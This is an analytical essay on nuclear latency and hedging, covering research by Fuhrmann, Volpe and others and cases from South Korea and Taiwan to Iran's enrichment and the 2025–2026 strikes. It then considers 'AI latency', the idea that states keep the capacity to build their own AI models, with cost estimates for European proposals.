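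Fuhrmann's book, *Influence without Arms*, returned to the question with a different method. *Reaping Rewards* (2024), the chapter containing the main tests, uses a design-based approach to examine what changed when a state became latent. In this approach, the researcher chooses comparisons that come as close as possible to an experiment, typically by following similar states before and after only some of them acquire the capability being studied. The outcomes were fatal disputes, international crises, how closely other states' foreign policies agreed with the latent state's, and deployments of American troops. Fuhrmann also separated states with laboratory plants from those able to make a bomb's worth of material, and restrained programmes from those aimed at a weapon. He used twenty case studies to find out what leaders believed about latency.

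Matthew Fuhrmann reports in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that nuclear latency led to fewer crises and better relations with adversaries. Adversaries were also less likely to build nuclear weapons, and American allies with latency got stronger defence commitments. But states that others believed to be racing for a bomb risked war and arms races. The gain for allies fits the case of Japan, which hinted at building a bomb and received fresh American reassurance.

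### Why the studies disagree and what they cannot settle

The studies disagree partly because they address different questions. A latent state may suffer fewer armed attacks but also face more sanctions and diplomatic pressure, so evidence that latency invites coercion does not show that it fails to deter attacks. Mehta and Whitlark also compared latency with a working arsenal and concluded that it is not a general substitute, which Fuhrmann does not dispute.

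Researchers disagree about whether latency deters at all. Fuhrmann argues that this is because earlier studies, including his own with Tkach, tested for a single effect of latency and not for the conditions that make it succeed or fail. This is plausible because 22 of the 31 countries in the data built at least some of their plants for military purposes, so an average over all 31 mixes states that frightened their neighbours with states that did not. A small change in which outcomes or years a researcher includes could then change whether latency appears to deter on average.

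The deeper difficulty is that states choose whether to become latent for reasons that also affect how others treat them, which statisticians call a selection effect. Some of this effect is fairly easy to remove. Latent states tend to be richer and more powerful than others, but researchers can measure wealth and power and control for them in a regression. Following the same state over time removes the influence of things that do not change, such as its location, and comparing it with similar states over the same years removes worldwide trends such as the end of the Cold War.

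No method removes unmeasured causes that change at about the same time as latency, and these could distort the results in either direction. A government may start to enrich uranium because it expects a war, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. Or it may get the technology because it is on good terms with its suppliers, which would make latency look more peaceful than it is. The second possibility is serious because 27 of the 31 countries had foreign help with at least one plant.

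Restraint raises the same problem. Fuhrmann finds that restrained programmes bring benefits, but states can show restraint more easily when nobody is threatening them. Brazil and Argentina opened their plants to each other after their relations had begun to improve, so better relations were partly a cause of their restraint, and a study could mistake them for its result.

The evidence leaves out states that never became latent. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) makes this point about weapons programmes, using data on 1950 to 2000 and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. It argues that since the late 1970s, only inward-looking regimes with little to lose from sanctions have kept pursuing the bomb. Sanctions on them mostly failed, but the threat of sanctions had already stopped the others. If the same applies to enrichment, the states that have plants today are those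 that could withstand the consequences or had a powerful friend's permission, and their experience would understate the harm latency would do to a newcomer. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) make a related criticism of research on threats by nuclear-armed states, which they think neglects how governments choose when to make such threats.

There are also very few cases. Fuhrmann and Tkach's model contains many observations, each covering a pair of states in a given year, but only 31 countries ever had the plants. It counts Japan's relations with China and with Russia as separate evidence about latency, although both depend on the same Japanese programme. A few countries could therefore account for much of the result. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a visible and restrained programme does not endanger its owner and may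 help it a little, but they are not strong enough to show that it keeps the peace.

### Bargaining power in the middle

Besides deterring other states, a latent state may bargain with a stronger one, offering not to build a bomb in return for aid, technology or a promise of protection. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argued that a state bargaining this way can have too much latency as well as too little. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, explains this as a trade-off between threats and assurances. The state must be able to threaten to build a bomb and also promise credibly to stop if it gets what it wants. More capability strengthens the threat but weakens the promise.

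The inequality above shows why the peak is in the middle, because a concession is worth buying only if it changes what the state will do. Invented figures make this easier to see:

| Capability | Chance that it builds a bomb if refused | Chance that it builds one even if paid | Difference the payment makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Middle | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| High | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

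A state with little capability has little to bargain with. If it has a great deal, others no longer believe it will stop, so they would rather spend their money on preventing or preparing for its bomb than on a deal. Volpe argues that a state's bargaining position is strongest around the point where it can produce fissile material. He tests the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, all of which used their latency to put pressure on superpowers. These cases help show how such bargaining works, but they leave out governments that judged their position too weak to try.

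This conflicts with Fuhrmann's prediction that a state gains more influence the closer it is to a bomb. Fuhrmann replies that even a state with plenty of fissile material can reassure others by keeping its treaty commitments and not working on explosives. Volpe accepts that agreements can signal restraint but thinks that, once a state has produced the material, the drawbacks of sending a convincing signal outweigh the benefits.

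Japan gives each of them some support. When it bargained with Carter over the Tokai reprocessing plant in 1977, the plant was built but not yet open, so both sides still had something to trade. This is close to Volpe's middle position, although concern for the alliance seems to have moved Carter more than any fear of a Japanese bomb. Japan has accumulated far more plutonium since then, yet few foreign observers think it is about to build a weapon. Its case suggests that great capability need not destroy trust, as Fuhrmann says, but half a century of inspections and an American alliance have helped Japan build that trust.

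The two arguments are easier to reconcile if they apply to different aims. A state that only wants others to leave it alone does not have to give anything up, and being closer to a bomb probably helps as long as it seems content not to build one. A state that wants a concession has to give something up in exchange, which is easier for a government that has not yet finished its plant.

### The cost of staying at the threshold

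A state that gets close to a bomb and stops there has to keep spending money and effort to hold that position. Levite and Dalton write that it needs plans, some open and some secret, to protect its capability from governments that want to cap or reverse it, and to keep itself able to build a bomb. That means maintaining plants and material, and giving engineers enough work to keep up their skills. Japan could pass most of the cost on to electricity customers, but a warhead laboratory produces no electricity to sell, so a state that went all the way to the threshold would have to fund that part itself and either hide it or explain it to inspectors.

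The programme also creates people with an interest in going further, like those in the Brazilian air force behind the test shafts at Cachimbo. Levite and Dalton think the war the United States and Israel fought against Iran may also persuade some governments, including Iran's, that being at the threshold is not enough and only a weapon will protect them. Others may decide that the threshold is too dangerous to approach. By their account, though, most states that came near the threshold in the past stopped short or turned back.

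A state has less control over how other governments interpret its programme. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran's position was like having the parts of a car. Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, he said, but "each one serves its own purpose". An Iranian official might have thought this a good way to advertise the capability without admitting to a weapons programme, but foreign officials focused on the capability. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that a country enriching uranium to 60 per cent was in essence a threshold state, and Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, noted that no other country without nuclear weapons enriched to such levels.

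Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in his foreword to Levite and Dalton's study that the ambiguity of the threshold leaves intelligence officers and policymakers little room for error. They have to work out how far each component has advanced and what the government intends. He cites Iraq as an American intelligence failure. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons programmes that Saddam Hussein no longer had.

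## When stronger states have tolerated latency and when they have not

Governments have to decide whether to tolerate another state's nuclear plants, usually without good intelligence about its plans, and their decisions have varied widely. In January 1976 the United States got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a reprocessing plant from France. The following year the United States agreed to let Japan start up a similar plant. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection. The relationship between the two states explains much more of this variation than the technology does.

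### South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. He feared North Korea and doubted that the other division would stay. His plan needed plutonium, so South Korea sought to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India's test in 1974, American officials looked harder at such purchases and worked out what Park intended.

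The United States put pressure on both South Korea and France, which was selling it a reprocessing plant. Washington held up the finance for a South Korean power reactor, and Seoul ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant a few months later. In 1976 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its whole relationship with the country if it insisted on nuclear weapons. President Park did not yet have a bomb to take the place of some 40,000 American soldiers, and North Korea might have attacked while he was building one.

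President Carter nearly undid this result in 1977 by announcing that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops. South Korean ministers began to hint at a bomb again, and Carter shelved the withdrawal in 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power after Park's assassination, shut down most of the remaining weapons work in the early 1980s while he sought President Reagan's support. Some scientists carried on without much supervision, and in 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that they had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

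Taiwan began weapons research after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada well suited to making weapons plutonium, and it built a small reprocessing laboratory. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess and then dismantled the laboratory, but it later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with the evidence. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing, but Taiwan still depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel.

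The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy calls this method "alliance coercion" in a 2015 article about West Germany. Scholars usually explain an ally's restraint by the reassurance of its protector's guarantee. Gerzhoy finds this incomplete because a threatened ally will always have some doubt that its protector would fight a nuclear war for it, which gives it a reason to want a bomb. The protector therefore also has to threaten to leave if the ally goes ahead. The threat works only if the ally depends on the protector for its defence and believes the protector will stay if the ally gives way. An ally that expects to lose its protection anyway has little reason to comply, which is why Carter's plan was so damaging. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 because American officials had made its protection depend on its nuclear choices, and reassurance alone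 would not have been enough.

### Sweden and Italy

Sweden was neutral, so it had no formal guarantee to lose. Its military researchers had studied a bomb since 1945 and planned to get plutonium from reactors running on Swedish uranium. The United States undercut the plan by offering cheap enriched uranium for civilian use, which made the Swedish-fueled reactors look expensive. Swedish officers also expected American help in a war. They were right to, since under a secret 1960 policy paper the United States was to be ready to help defend Sweden against a Soviet attack, together with NATO or the United Nations.

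Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its weapons work. It never made an explicit bargain with the United States to trade restraint for protection. The governing Social Democrats were split over the bomb, and many officers came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional forces. American protection probably helped opponents of the bomb win the argument, though they might have won without it.

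In 1957 Italy joined France and West Germany in a secret plan to develop nuclear weapons, but Charles de Gaulle dropped the plan when he returned to power in France the next year. The United States then stationed nuclear missiles in Italy that neither government could launch without the other. It removed them in 1963 but kept nuclear bombs at Italian bases for Italian aircraft to carry in a war. Italy also got a seat in the NATO group that discusses nuclear plans. These arrangements gave Italy some of the standing of a nuclear power while the warheads stayed in American custody. Italy still put off ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1975.

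### Attacks on nuclear plants

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor from France for research, and IAEA inspectors monitored it. Israel's government did not believe inspection would keep Saddam Hussein from a bomb, and in June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs".

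After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment. Ten years later, in the Gulf War, American aircraft missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites, partly because nobody in Washington knew about them. Jeffrey Lewis called the raid's success a "popular myth" in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb*.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear plants or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies bombed and sabotaged a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied Germany, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were what he calls a "bolt from the blue".

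Governments have also considered attacks that they did not carry out. President Kennedy considered striking China's programme, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant in the 1970s. India and Pakistan each considered bombing the other, and the United States and South Korea each considered bombing North Korea. If each pair of attacker and target is counted once and the wartime Allies are treated as one attacker, Fuhrmann's survey of cases up to 2000 contains five pairs that led to an attack and seven that did not.

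Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps began collecting these cases in 2007, after the Syrian raid, as they explained on the site Good Authority. Their paper *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* uses the data for 1941 to 2000 to examine what makes an attack more likely. They found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not explain who held back. States attacked when they thought the other government might use a bomb or become more aggressive once it had one, and they would accept serious consequences to stop it. A history of violent conflict between the two states raised this fear, and so did a highly authoritarian government in the target. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, though several democracies had considered a bomb or built one.

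Individual cases suggest that the expected consequences of an attack influence whether states carry one out. The United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. In 2007 President Bush refused an Israeli request to destroy the Syrian reactor because he feared "severe blowback", and Israel destroyed it instead. There have been too few attacks for a statistical model to settle how much these consequences matter. The evidence that hostility matters is stronger, since Fuhrmann thinks it unimaginable that the United States would have bombed British plants in the early 1950s.

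### The theory of preventive war

A government may start a preventive war because it would rather fight now, while it is strong, than face a stronger rival later. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) applies this idea to nuclear weapons by analysing the choices of a state that might build a bomb, its adversaries and its protector, if it has one. An adversary here is a country that the state sees as a direct threat serious enough to justify a bomb, and that can go to war with the state without another adversary's support.

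The theory assumes that a bomb would shift power lastingly towards its owner and that the owner cannot make a binding promise not to exploit this. It also assumes that the adversary can see the bomb coming and can do something about it. The adversary then compares the cost of attacking now with the harm it expects from the bomb. In the notation of the earlier inequality for deterrence by proliferation, C is the harm that the bomb would do to the adversary and q is the chance that the state builds one if nobody attacks it. Let e be the chance that a strike prevents the bomb and K the cost of the strike, including retaliation. Attacking pays if

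e × q × C > K.

Suppose C is 100, K is 20, and a strike has an even chance of working. If the adversary thinks the state has a 10 per cent chance of building a bomb, the expected benefit of attacking is 5, which is less than K, so it holds back. At 60 per cent, the expected benefit is 30, so it strikes. These figures are invented, but they show how a change in one government's estimate of another's intentions can cause a war even if nothing else changes.

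A state that expects to be attacked for building a bomb should not start building one. In a related article of the same year, Debs and Monteiro argue that some states start anyway because adversaries cannot see everything. If they could, the threat of attack would usually deter the state, and there would be neither a bomb nor a war. Because weapons work is partly hidden, a state may gamble on finishing before anyone notices, and an adversary may attack a state that is not building a bomb. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the second possibility.

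The theory implies that a state needs both a reason and an opportunity to build a bomb. A weak state with a dangerous enemy and no protector has the strongest reason but is also the easiest to attack. A strong state can deter an attack by itself, while a weak one may be able to finish a bomb under a protector's cover, which is why protectors have so much influence over weak allies. South Korea could not have built a bomb safely without American troops, so the threat to remove them was powerful. Monteiro and Debs think that threats work badly on strong allies, which could build a bomb without help, and that the protector has to offer them better protection instead. This fits Washington's treatment of Japan, which it mostly reassured.

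### Iran's path to 60 per cent

For a short time, the United States accepted the latency of an adversary, Iran, on agreed terms. Iran had halted a covert weapons programme in 2003 under international pressure and the risk of attack, but it kept working on enrichment, which it could present as civilian. In July 2015, in exchange for relief from sanctions, it agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and give inspectors wide access. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

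President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran announced that it would begin to back away from it too. According to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, an explosion damaged a centrifuge factory at the Natanz enrichment site in July 2020, and an attack, probably by Israel, hit the site again on 11 April 2021. Five days later Iran began to enrich to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. An analysis in War on the Rocks suggests that Tehran hoped its growing capability would push Washington back into the agreement or into a new one. Talks with the Biden administration produced neither.

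When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) examines how Iran used this position during the regional war that followed. The position seemed useful at first. American officials worried that too much pressure would lead Iran to expand its programme, and they persuaded Britain, France and Germany not to censure it at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024. The United States also responded cautiously to attacks by Iran's allies in the region, until one of them killed American soldiers. Brewer thinks fear of Iran's nuclear programme contributed to this caution, though Washington also had other reasons to keep the war from spreading.

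Iran's nuclear programme did not restrain Israel. In April 2024 a senior Iranian commander warned that Israeli attacks on nuclear sites, or even threats to attack them, might make Iran change its nuclear doctrine. Israel then struck air defences that protected one of the sites. On 26 October it destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Israel's war in Lebanon had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in December Syria's pro-Iranian government fell. Iran had relied on its missiles and allies to protect the nuclear programme, and both had now failed.

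Iranian officials made fewer threats as the danger grew. That autumn the head of the nuclear programme stressed how many steps it would take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were quietly working on computer modelling, explosives and metals that could help them build a weapon. American officials did not regard this as a renewed weapons programme. But in July 2024 US intelligence agencies dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the work needed for a testable device, and around the end of the year Iran reportedly began looking into a quicker, cruder design. Brewer calls this work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

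### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. Israel also killed senior commanders and scientists. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons. The IAEA had found no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The strikes did not eliminate the 60 per cent uranium, which was in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

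On 28 February 2026 Trump announced "major combat operations" against Iran. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but they have continued to exchange strikes on a smaller scale, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States is blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz and is still attacking ships there.

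In October Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. A month later Trump told CNN that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in the talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026). On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said diplomacy was still possible but "there is no trust".

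Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the 2025 strikes. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. It declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, and the IAEA has never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Stephen writes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent.

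### Whether Iran stopped too soon or went too far

One reading of these events is that Iran should have built the bomb, because it took on most of the danger of a weapons programme without getting a weapon. ELIAMEP's *The strategy Iran built for forty years* (2026) points to North Korea, which tested a device in 2006 and has not suffered a foreign attack since. A few months after the June strikes, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) suggested that officials in Tehran might decide it had been a mistake to stay at the threshold for so long.

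North Korea is a weak comparison for Iran because it was already hard to attack before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery could hit Seoul, and in 1994 the United States considered striking it but settled for a deal. Iran relied on its missiles and Hezbollah for similar protection. Once Israel had weakened both, a visible rush to a bomb would probably have led to an earlier attack. Iran would have had a better chance while those defences were intact, but its enemies were watching then too, and Israel had repeatedly sabotaged the programme.

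The other reading is that Iran's nearness to a bomb brought on the attack. Brewer finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, and he treats the case as a test of Fuhrmann's theory. Iran could produce fissile material, its vital interests were at stake, and Brewer thinks its programme was arguably ambiguous enough to meet the theory's third condition. Deterrence should therefore have worked, but it failed. It is doubtful, however, that Iran met the third condition. It enriched uranium to a level for which it had no convincing civilian need, its officials talked about changing doctrine, and its scientists were doing weapons-related work. Israel had good reason to put q, the chance of a bomb if it did nothing, very high. If Iran did not meet the third condition, the case fits Fuhrmann's warning that states without visible restraint invite attack.

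The second reading is more convincing for 2024 and 2025, but it does not account for the 2015 agreement, which the United States abandoned even though Iran had shown restraint under it. Iran's government could reasonably conclude that restraint would not protect it for longer than one American presidency. It is also unclear what Iran should do after the strikes. Iran International reports that Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute thinks they could strengthen the advocates of a bomb but could also make continued hedging more attractive, since Iran is so open to sabotage and air strikes. Ray Takeyh argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that repeated strikes, which Israeli officials call "mowing the grass", may delay the programme without ending it.

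### South Korea asks again

The United States is discussing enrichment with South Korea while fighting to reduce Iran's. Seoul had asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess, but the two countries' 2015 nuclear agreement did not grant it. In October 2025 Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed to widen South Korea's rights and to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks opened in June 2026. By July the Korean news agency Newspim reported that progress on enrichment and reprocessing was much slower than expected.

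Washington has commercial reasons for its new attitude. It wants to build many reactors, and an American official said in Seoul in October that Korean companies were almost mandatory partners (Park, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026). In *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, Maru Kim (2026) argues that the old restrictions addressed a real proliferation risk, but that both South Korea and the market for nuclear fuel have since changed. The country is now a democracy with decades of inspected nuclear power, and it still depends on American troops.

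The new attitude is inconsistent. On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that left open the possibility of enrichment on Saudi soil, subject to a two-year joint study. The next day Trump made the agreement conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. Ellen Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (2026) treats the agreement as a precedent that South Koreans are watching closely. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) criticises Washington for being more open to a Saudi programme than to a Korean one.

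South Korean politicians have made their case harder by calling openly for the ability to build nuclear weapons. *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026) reports that Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in June that such talk could complicate the negotiations. Other allies are also reconsidering their position. Levite and Dalton report that Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential" and that in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Washington can still threaten to withdraw protection, but allies that already expect it to leave have less reason to comply.

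### What separates the tolerated from the suppressed

The cases differ in how friendly the stronger and weaker states were, how much outsiders could see of the weaker state's nuclear program, how close that state was to a bomb, and what the stronger state had to risk or give up to stop it.

| Case | Tie to the stronger state | What outsiders could see | Distance from a bomb | Cost of stopping it | Result |
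|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1977 | Dependent ally | Declared, inspected plant | A few years | A rift with a major ally | Tolerated |
| Italy, 1960s and 1970s | Dependent ally | Mostly open programme | Years | Sharing American weapons | Accepted sharing |
| Sweden, 1960s | Friendly neutral | Partly secret research | Years | Cheap fuel | Stopped by choice |
| South Korea, 1970s | Very dependent ally | Secret weapons work | Years | Some strain on the alliance | Stopped under threat |
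| Taiwan, 1988 | Very dependent partner | Secret weapons work | Perhaps a year or two | Little | Stopped under threat |
| Iraq, 1981 | Enemy of Israel | Inspected reactor | Years | One air raid | Bombed |
| Iran, 2025 | Enemy of Israel and the United States | Inspected plants, secret research | Weeks for the material, months for a device | A twelve-day war | Bombed |

How stronger states oppose latency depends largely on whether the other state is a friend or an enemy. They negotiated with their friends or threatened to leave them, and they bombed only their enemies. A friend's bomb does less harm, so C in the inequality is small and an attack is never worthwhile. Friends were not always permitted latency, however. South Korea was refused it despite being as much an ally as Japan, which was allowed it.

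A hedging state's dependence on a stronger state determines whether pressure will work. Dependence also makes the hedge safer to tolerate, because a state that needs its protector can be expected to stop short of building a bomb. But it lets a protector that changes its mind force the state to close its plants. South Korea and Taiwan depended so heavily on the United States that they had little room to bargain.

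Openness about nuclear work helped states that others were already inclined to trust. Inspections of Japan's plants supported its claim to have a civilian programme, while the discovery of secret work in South Korea and Taiwan discredited their similar claims. A state that is open with an enemy can make an attack easier by showing where its plants are. Secrecy is no safer, because it leads the enemy to assume the worst.

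Breakout speed matters less than public debate suggests. Japan could have built a bomb faster than Iraq could in 1981, but only Iraq was bombed. Speed becomes important when the states are hostile, because a short breakout time leaves the stronger state less time to find out what is happening and respond. By 2025, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb before diplomacy had any effect, which raised the pressure on Israel.

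The difficulty of stopping a programme can protect a state that fails the other tests. A single reactor is an easy target, as the strikes on Iraq and Syria showed. Fuhrmann expected Iran's many plants to make a strike less likely to succeed. The 2025 strikes went ahead after Israel had weakened Iran's means of retaliation, but they left the uranium in Iran. The programme's size therefore helped it survive but did not prevent the attack.

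These conditions come from the few cases they explain, so we should expect them to fit. Pakistan in the 1980s is a harder test. It was secretly enriching uranium at Kahuta with centrifuge designs stolen from Europe, and it was close to a bomb. It also depended on American arms and money, and its neighbor India was a much stronger enemy. The conditions predict that Washington would threaten Pakistan and that India would attack it.

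India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, hoping for Israeli help, but called it off at the last minute. Rajiv Gandhi reconsidered the idea in 1986 and 1987. According to Fuhrmann, officials held back partly because they feared that "the international community would condemn us". Pakistan could also have bombed Indian nuclear plants in return, and had considered doing so in 1984. The prospect of condemnation and retaliation explains why India did not attack, though Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics would lead us to expect such consequences to matter little.

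The American response is harder to explain. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Kahuta, as the conditions predict. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it waived the sanctions and agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package. Pakistan still depended on the United States, but the United States could no longer cut off aid without damaging its own effort in Afghanistan. Dependence therefore has to be measured in both directions. From 1985 American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until some months after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush refused, and most American aid stopped.

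## What AI latency would consist of

A nuclear option depends on things that outsiders can find and count, such as a centrifuge hall or a store of plutonium. It is harder to say what a state would need for a similar option on AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to define this in a May 2026 proposal.

They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that an independent European supply of digital technology would take $300 billion and ten years. They also oppose relying solely on the best foreign models, because a state that did so would have nothing to fall back on if it lost access to them. They therefore want a coalition of willing countries to keep the capacity to build a "good enough" model in a crisis. Each member would contribute an organisation that already employs suitable engineers. For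 France this might be Mistral, and for Germany the Sovereign Tech Agency, which supports the maintenance of open-source software. Britain could enlarge its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, or the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for public services.

### The five elements

A permanent laboratory would do most of the peacetime work, distilling leading open-weight models and adapting them again whenever better ones appear. Ward-Jackson and McBride's example is SEA-LION, a family of models from the state-backed programme AI Singapore. Its engineers further trained published models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, for Southeast Asian languages. This costs far less than training a large model from scratch, and Singapore now has people who can modify models as well as use them. SEA-LION is weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal,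 because its engineers started with existing models, while the coalition might have to build a full general-purpose model of its own in a severe crisis.

To have AI latency, a state would need good datasets and enough domestic computing power for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It would also need specialists in every stage from preparing data to running the finished model, so that foreign suppliers were not the only ones with the expertise. Its government would buy some open-source systems and regularly practise moving its services from one model to another.

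Finally, the members would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of online access that hits critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. But Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to send, so a copy of it would not oblige any member to hand over its chips.

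They do not say what their plan would cost or how fast the coalition should be able to build, but Mistral's newest model can be used to roughly estimate the breakout time. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. After a public preview in early October, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and then published the weights. A state with the chips, data and team ready might need about three months. Assembling the team takes much longer. Mistral started in 2023 with three researchers and now has about 300.

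The American order of 12 June lasted 19 days. If a coalition had begun training a model like Large 4 that evening, it would have been less than a third of the way through when Fable 5 came back. In a cutoff that short, the only useful parts of the plan would have been open-weight models already running and officials who knew how to switch to them.

### Three policies that AI latency resembles

A state can also protect itself by buying from several foreign developers. Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives*, which predates *The Moonshot*, recommended government-backed contracts for this and distinguished three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, it may cut back service when chips are scarce, or its government may stop the service. Having several suppliers protects a state well against high prices and fairly well against shortages, but poorly against a cutoff if all the suppliers are American,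 because one government can order all of them to stop. A buyer also cannot stockpile the service as it would oil. To prepare for a cutoff, Leicht suggested that European allies jointly keep a developer such as Mistral as a fallback, which comes close to AI latency.

A ministry can download an open-weight model and have it working within days, but some models have restrictive licences. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that Meta's licence for Llama prohibits most military uses, and they expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* adds that published weights come without the safety tools, compliance systems and hosting that a commercial provider supplies. AI latency includes the ability to run open models, but it also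 requires engineers who can alter them and chips to train a replacement if new open models stop being released.

A frontier programme continuously produces leading models, which costs far more than keeping the means to build a weaker one. Mistral falls somewhere between the two. It keeps training and selling models, so France already has an active programme for models behind the frontier. In nuclear terms that is more than latency, though these models are less powerful than the one France might want in a crisis.

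### Rival plans and their prices

Leicht's *The Moonshot* proposes the most expensive plan. His coalition would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Governments would provide most of the money and own much of the company, as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. The company would buy about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Frederike estimates in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that Europe now has about 2 gigawatts of capacity for this kind of computing.

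Leicht estimated the number of chips by assuming that the project would need about as much computing as one large American developer had already scheduled. He admits that his figures may be far off but trusts their order of magnitude. The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
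| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying about half of the coalition's existing AI sector | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

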